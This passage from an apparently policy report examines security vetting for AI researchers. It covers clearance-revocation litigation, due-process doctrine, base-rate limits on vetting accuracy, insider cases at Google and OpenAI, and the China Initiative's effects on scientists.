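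All four firms sued and won. Howell (2025) wrote in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that no previous president had issued such an order against a prominent law firm. The judge in Jenner & Block's case found that stripping its lawyers of clearances because of the firm's clients violated the First Amendment, according to *Trump order hitting ex-Mueller prosecutor's firm is unconstitutional* (Axios, 2025). *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) notes that by June 2025, every court to rule on one of these orders had permanently blocked it in full.

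Another order, in March 2025, named individuals, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Liz Cheney, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). It also covered Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and federal employees in national security cases. He often needs to see classified information to represent them, so losing his clearance threatened his practice.

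In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to temporarily restore lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance. He described the revocation as "retribution" for Zaid's work (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025). Ali thought Zaid would probably succeed with his claims of retaliation and denial of due process (Nonprofit Issues, *DC Court enjoins revocation of security clearance*). The ruling addressed the "summary revocation" of clearances to punish lawyers, so agencies could still assess Zaid in the ordinary way (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The government said it would obey the order while it appealed, but left open revoking the clearance again for new reasons (Foretek, *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*, 2026).

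The Justice Department moved to drop its appeals in the law-firm cases on 2 March 2026 but decided within a day to continue them, and the court allowed it to, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The D.C. Circuit heard the firms' cases on 14 May and had scheduled Zaid's for the same day.

At that hearing, the government argued that courts may not review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, even if the reason was race or religion (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). That position is hard to reconcile with *Webster* and with what the Supreme Court assumed in Brawner's case. The government's argument from *Lee*, which binds the panel, is stronger. Paul Clement, representing the firms, replied that *Lee* concerned an individual, whereas these orders covered entire firms.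 The Texas Lawbook reports that one Perkins Coie lawyer received a clearance on 12 February 2025 after an exhaustive individual assessment, less than a month before the order against the firm.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a decision within weeks, but the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. New disputes are still arising. In August, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said he would sue to recover his clearance (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his*, 2026).

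A victory for Zaid and the firms would probably protect AI researchers less than it seems. It would discourage presidents from openly punishing a whole company or a named critic. But an official who disliked Hannah's posts about AI policy could still refuse her a clearance through the normal process by citing her in-laws in Chengdu. The refusal would look routine, and under *Lee* a court would probably decline to ask whether the in-laws were the real reason.

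### The government's reasons for limited review

The government has two serious arguments for keeping judges out of clearance decisions. One is that explaining a decision can expose the intelligence source behind it. If the NSA intercepted a call in which a Chinese official mentioned approaching Hannah, telling her about the call might reveal which phone the agency was listening to. If only three people knew about the approach, even a vague summary could reveal this.

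The other argument, from *Egan*, is that adjudicators make predictions. A court can decide whether Hannah used cannabis in March, but nobody can prove whether she would give in if someone threatened her father-in-law. Judges have no special skill at such predictions and would not be responsible for the damage if they predicted wrongly.

The need for secrecy and the difficulty of predicting who is dangerous are limited arguments against court review of clearance decisions. Federal judges already examine classified evidence in private, in cases about surveillance warrants and Guantánamo detainees, and sometimes let lawyers with clearances see it for a client. Most clearance cases involve debts, drugs and relatives, which reveal nothing about intelligence sources. Judges also predict dangerousness when they set bail. In clearance cases, they could leave the prediction to the agency and still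 check whether it had the right person, followed its own rules and acted for a lawful reason.

*El-Ganayni* shows why it is difficult for courts to check an agency's reason for refusing a clearance. If the agency says it would have refused the clearance anyway, a judge has to examine the merits to find out whether that is true. A court that doesn't examine them has to accept the agency's word, which would make the ban on discrimination almost unenforceable.

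### Unclassified private research

The reasoning in *Egan* fits unclassified private research poorly. The president's authority over government secrets does not automatically extend to a company's model weights, and working in one's profession is not a favour from the government in the way that access to its secrets is. Only the argument that clearance decisions are predictions about a person's future conduct applies equally well to classified work and unclassified private research.

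Some courts have nevertheless deferred where no classified information was involved. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), the Federal Circuit applied *Egan* to an accounting technician and a commissary worker whose Defense Department jobs were "sensitive" but did not require clearances. Both worked for the government, so the case only weakly supports excluding someone from a private laboratory.

*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) helps researchers more. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind-farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit would not review his judgement about the national security risk, but held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. If courts treated a researcher's career the same way, she would get reasons and a chance to answer them, though a judge might not rule on whether she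 was dangerous.

When the government takes away a liberty or property interest that the Constitution protects, courts decide what procedure it owes by weighing the factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

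Courts usually reject clearance cases before applying this test, because they hold that nobody has a protected interest in a clearance. Researchers' due process rights under an AI vetting scheme therefore depend heavily on the scheme's legal form.

The weighing can be put roughly as a formula. A hearing is worth holding if

eL > C + qH

Here L is what a wrongly excluded person loses, and e is the share of hearings that correct a wrongful exclusion. C is the cost of a hearing, q is the chance that it leads to approving a real insider who then does harm, and H is the cost of that harm.

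Suppose a hearing costs $20,000. Hannah might lose $30,000 if she had to find another project, $200,000 if a secrecy law temporarily shut her out of her specialty, and $1 million if she had to leave AI research. The last column below assumes that one hearing in 50,000 lets in an insider who does $1 billion of damage, which adds $20,000 to the average cost of a hearing. These figures are only illustrations, and courts do not weigh costs this literally.

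| Legal route | Assumed loss | Share of hearings that must correct an error, ignoring insiders | The same, counting insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of a government contract | $30,000 | 67% | Over 100%, so never worthwhile |
| Secrecy statute | $200,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Licence to do research | $1 million | 2% | 4% |

The result depends heavily on q, which nobody can measure. If one hearing in 1,000 let in such an insider, the expected damage would be $1 million per hearing, and a hearing would not be justified even under a licensing scheme. This possibility is the government's best argument for erring on the side of exclusion. But the same reasoning would justify excluding people on very little evidence, and it ignores the value of the research they would have done.

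#### A condition of government contracts

The government could require AI companies to let only vetted staff work on the models it buys. The NSA might take a similar approach to code-breaking research. This is probably the easiest route legally, because customers can generally set terms for their suppliers. The government also gets the most help here from *NASA v. Nelson*, the ruling on background checks for laboratory contractors.

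Courts give the Pentagon considerable freedom over what it buys. In September 2026 a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The case concerned a company's products, so it does not show that the Pentagon could exclude the company's staff from other work.

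If Hannah failed the check but could join another team, her private interest would be like Brawner's, and a court might require no hearing at all. There would still be a risk of error. An investigator might attribute someone else's posts to her, for example, and a written notice with a chance to reply would let her correct the mistake at little expense. The government would have a strong interest in protecting a system it was buying, but a notice about unclassified posts would hardly threaten that interest.

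Her position would change if the condition covered everyone at the company and all the leading companies had such contracts. She could no longer avoid the check by changing teams or employers, and her loss would look more like Greene's, which also resulted from a contract condition. A court should then require much more. The government would also find it harder to defend a condition that controlled research it had not paid for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make charities adopt its views on prostitution as a condition of funding, because this regulated their speech outside the funded programme.

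Eisenhower's order covers only access to classified information, so the contract clause would have to provide for an appeal. Otherwise, rejected researchers would have to argue for one in court.

#### A statute making the research secret

Congress could instead make some AI research secret by law, whoever produced it. The Atomic Energy Act already does this for nuclear weapons. Its definition of Restricted Data covers information about their design, manufacture and use, whether or not the government created or paid for it. Lawyers often call such information "born secret" because it is classified without an official decision.

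The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can restrict private ideas as the Atomic Energy Act does. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article, based on unclassified sources, about how hydrogen bombs work. A district judge temporarily banned publication, but the government dropped the case on appeal after other publications printed similar information.

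If Hannah worked on cheaper ways to train models and a statute covered them, she would need a clearance to continue her research. Even if she stopped, she would still know what was in her unpublished drafts. Her co-authors abroad would probably be ineligible, and her husband's background would count against her under the usual guidelines.

*Egan* would apply most strongly here, because the information would have much the same legal status as a government secret. A court might follow *El-Ganayni* and never reach the *Mathews* factors. Hannah would reply that Egan had asked for access to the Navy's secrets, whereas she wanted to keep working on her own ideas. If the court accepted that this gave her a protected interest, the interest would be substantial. The risk of error would also be greater than in most nuclear cases, since adjudicators have little experience of researchers who talk to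 foreigners every week.

The government would argue that hearings could spread the techniques Congress wanted to keep secret. That risk would justify closed hearings and lawyers with clearances, but Hannah's cannabis use and family ties are not secrets about machine learning. Congress could settle this by specifying what review researchers should get, as *Egan* allows.

#### A licence to do research

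Under a licensing scheme, nobody could do certain AI research without the government's permission, even at their own company and with their own money. This route would affect the most people and be the hardest to combine with limited review.

The closest precedent is a Korean War scheme to screen merchant seamen, who worked for private shipping companies and many of whose jobs involved no government secrets. The Coast Guard kept suspected security risks off ships, gave them only vague reasons and did not reveal its informants. In *Parker v. Lester* (1955), the Ninth Circuit recognised the danger of sabotage but would not let anonymous accusations end someone's career, and held that these procedures violated due process.

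The Supreme Court has reached similar conclusions in cases about admission to the bar. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), it ruled that New Mexico could exclude an applicant from practicing law only for reasons connected with his fitness to do so. The state had rejected Rudolph Schware largely because, many years earlier, he had belonged to the Communist Party, been arrested and used aliases. In *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), the Court held that a rejected applicant was entitled to confront the people whose accusations had counted against him.

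Hannah's private interest would be greatest here, because a refusal would end her career in the licensed field, at least within the United States. A mistake about her in-laws or her pseudonymous account could waste her years of training. She would have a strong claim to detailed reasons, the unclassified evidence, a hearing before someone independent and an appeal to a court. She could also challenge the rule that doubt counts against the applicant, since the state would be taking away an occupation she already had.

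The government's interest would depend on how narrowly it defined the licence. That interest would be strong for work on a method of breaking widely used encryption, and weak for ordinary conference papers, which thousands of people abroad could write. A broad licence would require hearings for many people who posed little danger.

If the scheme also restricted publication, it would raise a separate First Amendment problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case, the Supreme Court required that censors bear the burden of proof and that courts review their decisions promptly. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel applied this reasoning to licences for publishing encryption code, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is no longer binding precedent.

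### People with no appeal

Most appeal rights begin with a formal decision to refuse or revoke something. Many people who lose work because of vetting never receive one.

Nobody has sponsored Hannah for a clearance, and she cannot appeal that. If a contractor sponsored her and then withdrew the offer because the process was taking too long, her case would normally end without a decision. Contractors' hearing rights do not cover the loss of an interim clearance during an investigation or decisions about who needs access. An agency could therefore remove a researcher by deciding that her project did not need her, although using that as a pretext would abuse the rules.

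Foreign researchers are often worse off. Someone who is ineligible because of citizenship has no individual finding to dispute, and explaining their family ties would make no difference.

Private hiring is the largest gap. A company that expects trouble over Hannah's husband can choose another candidate and tell her only that competition was strong. If it relied on a report from a commercial background-check firm, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would generally require it to give her a copy before rejecting her, but not if a manager looked at her publications and noticed the Shanghai co-author. Discrimination law might help her, but she would first have to find out why the company rejected her.

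Government help with private vetting could make this harder to detect. Suppose an official told a company that Hannah was "a concern" and the company then dropped her application. The company could say it had made the decision, and the agency could say it had only offered advice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that used informal warnings to stop distributors from selling certain books. Hannah could rely on that ruling if she could prove that the official had pressured the company, but a phone call between two security officers might leave no record that she could obtain.

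## Wrongful exclusions and missed insiders

An appeal can correct a false allegation, but most refusals are based on a prediction about whether the researcher would protect secrets. A rejected researcher cannot prove that she would have protected them, because she was never given access.

### What counts as a mistake

An investigator who reads the wrong person's criminal record has made an error. It is harder to say whether a refusal is an error when the facts are right and the adjudicator followed the guidelines, but the applicant would never have done any harm. Such refusals must be common, because adjudicators judge risk rather than guilt. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 would eventually steal secrets, and heavy debt makes someone five times as likely to do so. If an adjudicator refused everyone with heavy debts, 199 of every 200 people refused would have stolen nothing, even though debt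 is a real warning sign.

Many refusals also concern honesty or obedience to rules rather than disloyalty. ClearanceJobs reports that drug-related denials in 2025 usually involved people who had failed to disclose their drug use, or who said they would continue because their state allowed it. An agency can reasonably distrust someone who hides cannabis use on a federal form, but very few such people would sell model weights.

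Agencies rarely learn that they have refused a clearance to someone harmless, because that person never gets the access that would have tested the agency's prediction. Approving a spy, however, may lead to an arrest and an inquiry, so officials have much more reason to fear wrongly approving someone than wrongly refusing them.

An agency could follow applicants whom it approved despite serious concerns, or who won on appeal, and check whether they caused more security incidents than other employees. There is little published research of this kind. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper comparing human insiders with untrustworthy AI systems, Martin and Mercer (2025) acknowledge that many personnel-security practices have little empirical evidence behind them.

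### How often agencies refuse people

The government does not publish an overall denial rate for clearances. The best comparison between agencies covers fiscal year 2014. The table combines figures from the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) and C4ISRNET (2015), a defence news site.

| Agency | Applications denied | Existing clearances revoked |
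|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | 9.2% | 1% or less |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| CIA | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| FBI | 0.1% | 1% or less |

The NSA's applicants are unlikely to have been 92 times as risky as the FBI's. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which collected the figures, warned that agencies' reporting practices differed. For example, one agency might count everyone it turned away on security grounds, while another counted only formal denials.

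The Defense Department's rate appears to be far lower. Jones reports in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* that the department's main adjudication facility closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials or revocations, or 0.22%. This probably understates the risk for a new applicant, because the total includes decisions about suitability and identity credentials as well as clearances. DCSA (2025) reports completing roughly 722,800 adjudications in fiscal year 2025, which at the same rate would have produced about 1,600 denials and revocations.

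All of these figures should be read with caution. GAO checked clearance data that seven agencies had reported to ODNI and found more than 60% of it unreliable. The rates also leave out people who withdrew when an investigation became difficult and people whose employers gave up waiting.

An AI scheme could fall anywhere in this range. If it covered mostly software engineers with ordinary lives, its rate might resemble the Defense Department's. If it added polygraphs and treated relatives in China as a serious concern, the intelligence agencies' rates would be a better guide.

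### The most accurate that vetting could be

The minimum number of false positives can be calculated from the denial rate and the share of insiders, however good the adjudicators are. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI scheme denied 2% of the 70,000 people in the broad case, or 1,400 people. If one person in 1,000 is an insider, there are 70 insiders. Even if adjudicators caught all 70, the other 1,330 people they denied, or 95% of denials, would not be insiders. If only one person in 10,000 is an insider, there are seven, and at least 99.5% of those denied are not insiders.

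In general, if *p* is the base rate and *d* is the share of people denied, then whenever *d* is larger than *p*:

share of denied people who are not insiders ≥ 1 − *p*/*d*

The polygraph calculation required assumptions about the test's accuracy. This one favors vetting by assuming that it misses nobody. The table replaces the illustrative 2% with rates agencies have reported.

| Denial rate | People denied in the broad case | Minimum share who are not insiders, at 1 in 1,000 | The same, at 1 in 10,000 |
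|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% (Defense Department, 2021) | 154 | 55% | 95% |
| 2% (illustration) | 1,400 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 6.5% (CIA, 2014) | 4,550 | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| 9.2% (NSA, 2014) | 6,440 | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The Defense Department's row looks much better than the others only because of the assumption that adjudicators catch every insider. They would need extraordinary judgement to deny only 154 people and still exclude all 70 insiders. With more typical judgement, a low denial rate mostly means that more insiders get through.

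A denial can be reasonable even if most of the people denied are harmless. Someone with a 5% chance of leaking a dangerous model is probably innocent, but a company might still be right to keep them away from it. The bound does rule out treating a denial as evidence that a person is a spy. If other employers refused to hire a researcher because she had failed vetting, they would nearly always be turning away someone harmless.

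### When insiders turn

Nearly all research on American spies comes from the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) covers 173 US citizens who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2007. Among those who began after 1990, 63% had a security clearance, which means the government had vetted them and decided to trust them.

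Herbig found that spies who began after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens, to have ties abroad and to act out of divided loyalties, which supports asking about foreign influence. But 80% of them received no money, so checks on unexplained wealth would have found nothing in those cases. Two-thirds volunteered rather than being recruited by a foreign service, so blackmail seems a less common route into spying than the clearance questionnaire might suggest.

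The study includes only people the authorities caught or identified. Careful spies may differ from careless ones in other ways, and investigators who focus on people with foreign ties will tend to catch spies with foreign ties.

Herbig's total also gives a rough base rate. The government caught about three spies a year, while some three to four million people held clearances at any one time. That is roughly one cleared person in 40,000 over a 30-year career. At that rate, the broad case would contain about two spies, and at least 99.9% of the 1,400 people denied would be harmless. The true rate for AI researchers could easily be higher, because some spies escape detection, many insiders steal for themselves or a competitor, and foreign governments may try harder to recruit people with access to advanced models.

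Checks before hiring can do little about people who change afterwards. Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders began to act against their organisations after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. A 2013 study of more than 120 British cases by the government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure found that only 6% of insiders had joined intending to abuse their access. In 76% of cases, the person decided to do so on their own initiative while employed.

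If the same were true of the broad case, only about four of the 70 insiders would already intend harm when investigators vetted them. Vetting might stop some of the others, because debts or family pressure can be visible before a person thinks of stealing. But it could not identify all 70, so the share of harmless people among those denied would be higher than the table's minimum.

### Two cases at AI companies

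#### Linwei Ding

In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, the usual example of a spy inside an AI company, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stand.

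Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

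Prosecutors have made public nothing to suggest that Ding was planning a theft when Google hired him in 2019, or that he had debts, crimes or dubious contacts that an investigator could have found. The citizenship rule for clearances would have excluded him because he was a Chinese citizen, but it would also have excluded every other Chinese citizen. If 38% of the people in the narrow case have Chinese first degrees, the same share as among researchers at US institutions in 2022, the rule could exclude up to 1,900 of them, minus those who have become US citizens.

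Continuous vetting could have found much more after Ding started. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. By early 2023 he was acting as chief executive of his own Chinese AI company, and late that year he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that Google detected and reported the copying, but according to the indictment, the company noticed it only in December 2023, after he had uploaded more files.

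#### Abdulrahman Alfozan

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The trial begins on 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). A judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

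Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him to a new AI venture, and that he had at least two Saudi bank accounts (ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026)). They also say he used an internal AI tool to identify OpenAI officials likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They have not said what he might have wanted any recordings for. *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that neither the FBI nor OpenAI has found evidence that he leaked anything.

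Investigators checking Alfozan's background when OpenAI hired him in July 2025 would have found much in his favour. He had lived in the United States since 2011, studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years and been a permanent resident since 2020. They would also have found foreign ties, perhaps including his role as a partner in a Saudi venture-capital firm, which he took up in 2025. An adjudicator could not have cleared him because he was not a citizen. His lawyers say he had a naturalisation interview scheduled for November 2026, so he might soon have become a citizen.

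The alleged contacts with the royal family would have been most useful to know about, but prosecutors' public statements do not establish when the contacts began. If they began after July 2025, an investigation at the time of hiring would have missed them. The rules for cleared people would have required him to report them, but he might not have complied. A security team found the device in a routine sweep two days after he allegedly installed it.

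If a jury acquits Alfozan, his foreign ties will look like those of thousands of other immigrant engineers. Anyone who cites his case now as proof that vetting would have worked assumes he is guilty.

These two cases are far too few to show that foreign staff pose the greater danger. About 63% of AI researchers at US institutions had foreign first degrees in 2022. If insiders were no more likely than anyone else to have a foreign background, two randomly chosen insiders would both have one about 40% of the time. Companies and the FBI may also watch foreign employees more closely, which would make foreign insiders more likely to be caught.

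### Fort Monmouth and Oppenheimer

The United States has made many such mistakes before. In 1953, Senator Joseph McCarthy looked for spies at the Army Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, which developed radar and other electronics. Over the following months, the Army suspended about 40 civilian employees, many of them engineers and most of them Jewish. Many of the allegations concerned relatives, friends or old political associations.

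The Army eventually reinstated nearly all of the 40 suspended employees, some not until 1958, after they had sued. Prosecutors charged none of them with spying. Even if two had been spies, 95% of those suspended would have been innocent.

The Signal Corps had employed real spies. Julius Rosenberg, whom the government executed in June 1953 for conspiring to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, worked there during the war, as did two members of his network, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant. All three had left by the end of the war, so officials were looking for spies years too late, among people who happened to have known these men or resembled them.

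J. Robert Oppenheimer's case is harder to classify. He had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war and was still advising the Atomic Energy Commission when it suspended his clearance in December 1953. After a hearing in April and May 1954, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commission agreed in June by four votes to one, shortly before the clearance would have expired.

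Oppenheimer's hearing was unfair. The FBI had listened to his conversations with his lawyers, and the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer could use secret files that the defence could not see. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision, saying that the commission had violated its own rules.

However, Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviet Union. After a fair hearing, a careful adjudicator today could refuse him a clearance under the guideline on personal conduct. That refusal would follow the rules but still exclude the wrong person, because there is no convincing evidence that he gave secrets to anyone. The 2022 order corrected the unfair procedure 68 years later, but no appeal could have restored the advice the government lost in the meantime.

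### The China Initiative and its effects

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, prosecuted people rather than vetting them. But it is still the best recent evidence of what happens when a government treats scientists' foreign ties as a warning sign, because researchers measured its effects on people who had not been accused.

MIT Technology Review analysed 77 of the programme's cases in December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or been convicted. The others were not necessarily innocent, since some were abroad or still awaiting trial. Only about a quarter of the cases involved charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. In others, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese affiliations. They charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen in January 2021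 and dropped the case a year later, after learning that he had not been required to disclose those affiliations.

When the department ended the programme, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had found no sign that bias had driven its prosecutions, but accepted that it had created a harmful perception of bias. That perception may have mattered more than the cases, because many thousands of scientists could imagine being prosecuted, although fewer than 200 people were.

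#### What scientists reported

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) analyses a survey, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at US universities. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Most respondents also wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, so the government should have wanted to keep most of them.

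The survey probably overstates how widespread the fear was. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the China Initiative, conducted it, and people who felt threatened had more reason to reply. The survey had no earlier results for comparison and no control group of other scientists, some of whom also think about leaving. The pandemic and a rise in anti-Asian violence may also have made people feel unsafe.

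#### What scientists did

Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on published papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and a growing share went to China. These figures measure behaviour, but they do not isolate the effect of the China Initiative, because departures were already rising before the initiative began in 2018, while China was spending heavily on research and recruiting scientists from abroad. Publications also lag behind moves, and a new affiliation does not always mean that a scientist has relocated.

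Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) used a better comparison in *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*. They studied a related campaign, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigations into grant-holders' foreign ties that began in 2018. Using publications by more than 113,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021, they compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the output of scientists with Chinese collaborators fell relative to that of the others, especially after accounting for the papers' impact. The gap was wider in fields that had received more NIH money and collaborated more with China.

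This design removes the effects of anything that affected all internationally minded scientists equally, such as the disruption of 2020. It cannot completely separate fear of investigation from other obstacles to working with China, including its longer border closures. The scientists also worked in the life sciences, where many experiments need laboratories and samples. AI researchers can collaborate online and switch employers more easily, so they might lose less output and emigrate more.

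A defender of the China Initiative could reply that it also hurt China. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) found that publication quality fell after 2018 among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. This counts as a success if the aim is to slow a rival, but that would be an odd aim for research that both sides publish.

These effects fell mostly on people who had never been refused clearance or charged, so the earlier figure of 1,400 denials leaves out part of the harm from vetting. If an AI scheme drove away 2% of the 23,900 US-based researchers in the broad case, the country would lose about 480 people, the same number as through a 2% denial rate.

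### One stolen model against many careers

Supporters of strict vetting can accept everything above and still argue that the exclusions are worth it, because hundreds of interrupted careers are a serious but limited harm, whereas one stolen model might cause a disaster. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) explains why theft is worse than most misuse by employees. Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer can no longer monitor or restrict its use. The thieves can remove its safety training, use it to speed up their own AI research or employ it in large-scale attacks. Some internal models also lack the safeguards of the public versions.

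Whether this argument succeeds depends on a few numbers. If each wrongful exclusion costs *L* and each theft would cost *H*, vetting is worthwhile when

*H* > *L* × (harmless people excluded ÷ thefts prevented)

The table applies this to the 1,400 denials in the broad case. It uses a loss of $1 million for each excluded person, as in the earlier example of someone forced out of AI research. In two rows vetting stops every insider, and in the other two it stops only the 6% who join intending harm. The true share is probably somewhere in between.

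| Base rate | Insiders stopped | Harmless people excluded for each one | Harm per theft needed to justify this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | All 70 | 19 | $19 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 4 | About 330 | $330 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | All 7 | 199 | $199 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4, on average | About 3,300 | $3.3 billion |

Vetting is easy to justify in the top row because a leading model costs far more than $19 million to develop. In the bottom row, whether it is justified depends on what thieves would do with the model. If a stolen model had a one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people, each theft would cause an expected 1,000 deaths. At $10 million per life, that is a loss of $10 billion, which would justify the exclusions even in the bottom row.

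These calculations assume that each excluded insider would have succeeded in stealing the model and that nobody else would have stolen it. A determined government could recruit another employee or break into the company's computers. If excluding an insider prevented a theft only one time in five, the harm required in the bottom row would be nearly $17 billion, and vetting would no longer be worthwhile on the same estimate of deaths. A theft also does less damage if rivals are close behind. If Chinese developers could match an American model within 90 days anyway, as some estimates suggest, thieves would gain about three months, which could matter enormously in a crisis but very little otherwise.

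The formula also omits the possibility that an excluded researcher will use their knowledge elsewhere. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged membership of the Communist Party, which he denied. Nobody ever proved that he had spied. The US government stopped him from leaving the country for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. If even one of the 1,400 excluded researchers contributed as much to a foreign AI programme, the harm could exceed that of the theft vetting was supposed to prevent.

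## Investigators, money and waiting time

DCSA could fairly easily investigate the 5,000 people in the narrow case. The 70,000 in the broad case would need about half as many Top Secret investigations as the agency does in a year, and would probably produce more disputed cases than the Pentagon's hearing office now reviews.

### Current caseload and waiting times

Overbaugh (2026), who was then also DCSA's acting director, reports in *Statement by Deputy Under Secretary of War for Intelligence and Security* that the agency carried out about 2.6 million "investigation activities" in fiscal year 2025. About 1.6 million of these were quick criminal history checks, so the total makes the agency's capacity look larger than it is. Only 426,400 were investigations for Secret clearances and 142,800 for Top Secret.

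ClearanceJobs reports the average waits that DCSA gave contractors in September 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

Older official figures look better partly because the government used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If nine cases take 100 days and one takes 600, the average is 150 days, but the average for the fastest 90% is 100. On that older measure, Top Secret cases across government took 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to GAO's February testimony on DCSA. A year later, the Performance Accountability Council reported 148 days for high-risk cases, the group that includes Top Secret. The system has therefore become faster, but it is still far from the council's new target of 75 days. Researchers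 with in-laws and co-authors in China would often be in the slowest tenth, so the newer averages are a better guide for them, though perhaps still too low.

In its 2025 review of high-risk programmes, GAO could not work out what percentage of agencies met the timeliness goals because the data was too unreliable.

Adjudication now takes longer than investigation, although it involves much less work. DCSA (2025) charges agencies $5,890 for a Top Secret investigation and only about $350 more to adjudicate it, so most of the 126 days must be spent in a queue. According to the minutes of a March 2026 meeting between officials and contractors, published by NISPPAC (2026), the advisory committee on industrial security, DCSA worked through its pending investigations faster than adjudicators could decide the finished cases. This left a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret-level and 9,000 Secret-level cases.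 An AI scheme that hired more investigators but no more adjudicators would cause the same problem.

The number of pending investigations is rising again. It fell to about 100,000 in January 2026, the lowest ever, and had reached 121,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. The Performance Accountability Council's supplementary figures for the same quarter show more than 152,000, perhaps because they include about 27,000 investigations of continuous-vetting alerts. The Council also reports a surge in requests from the military and other agencies.

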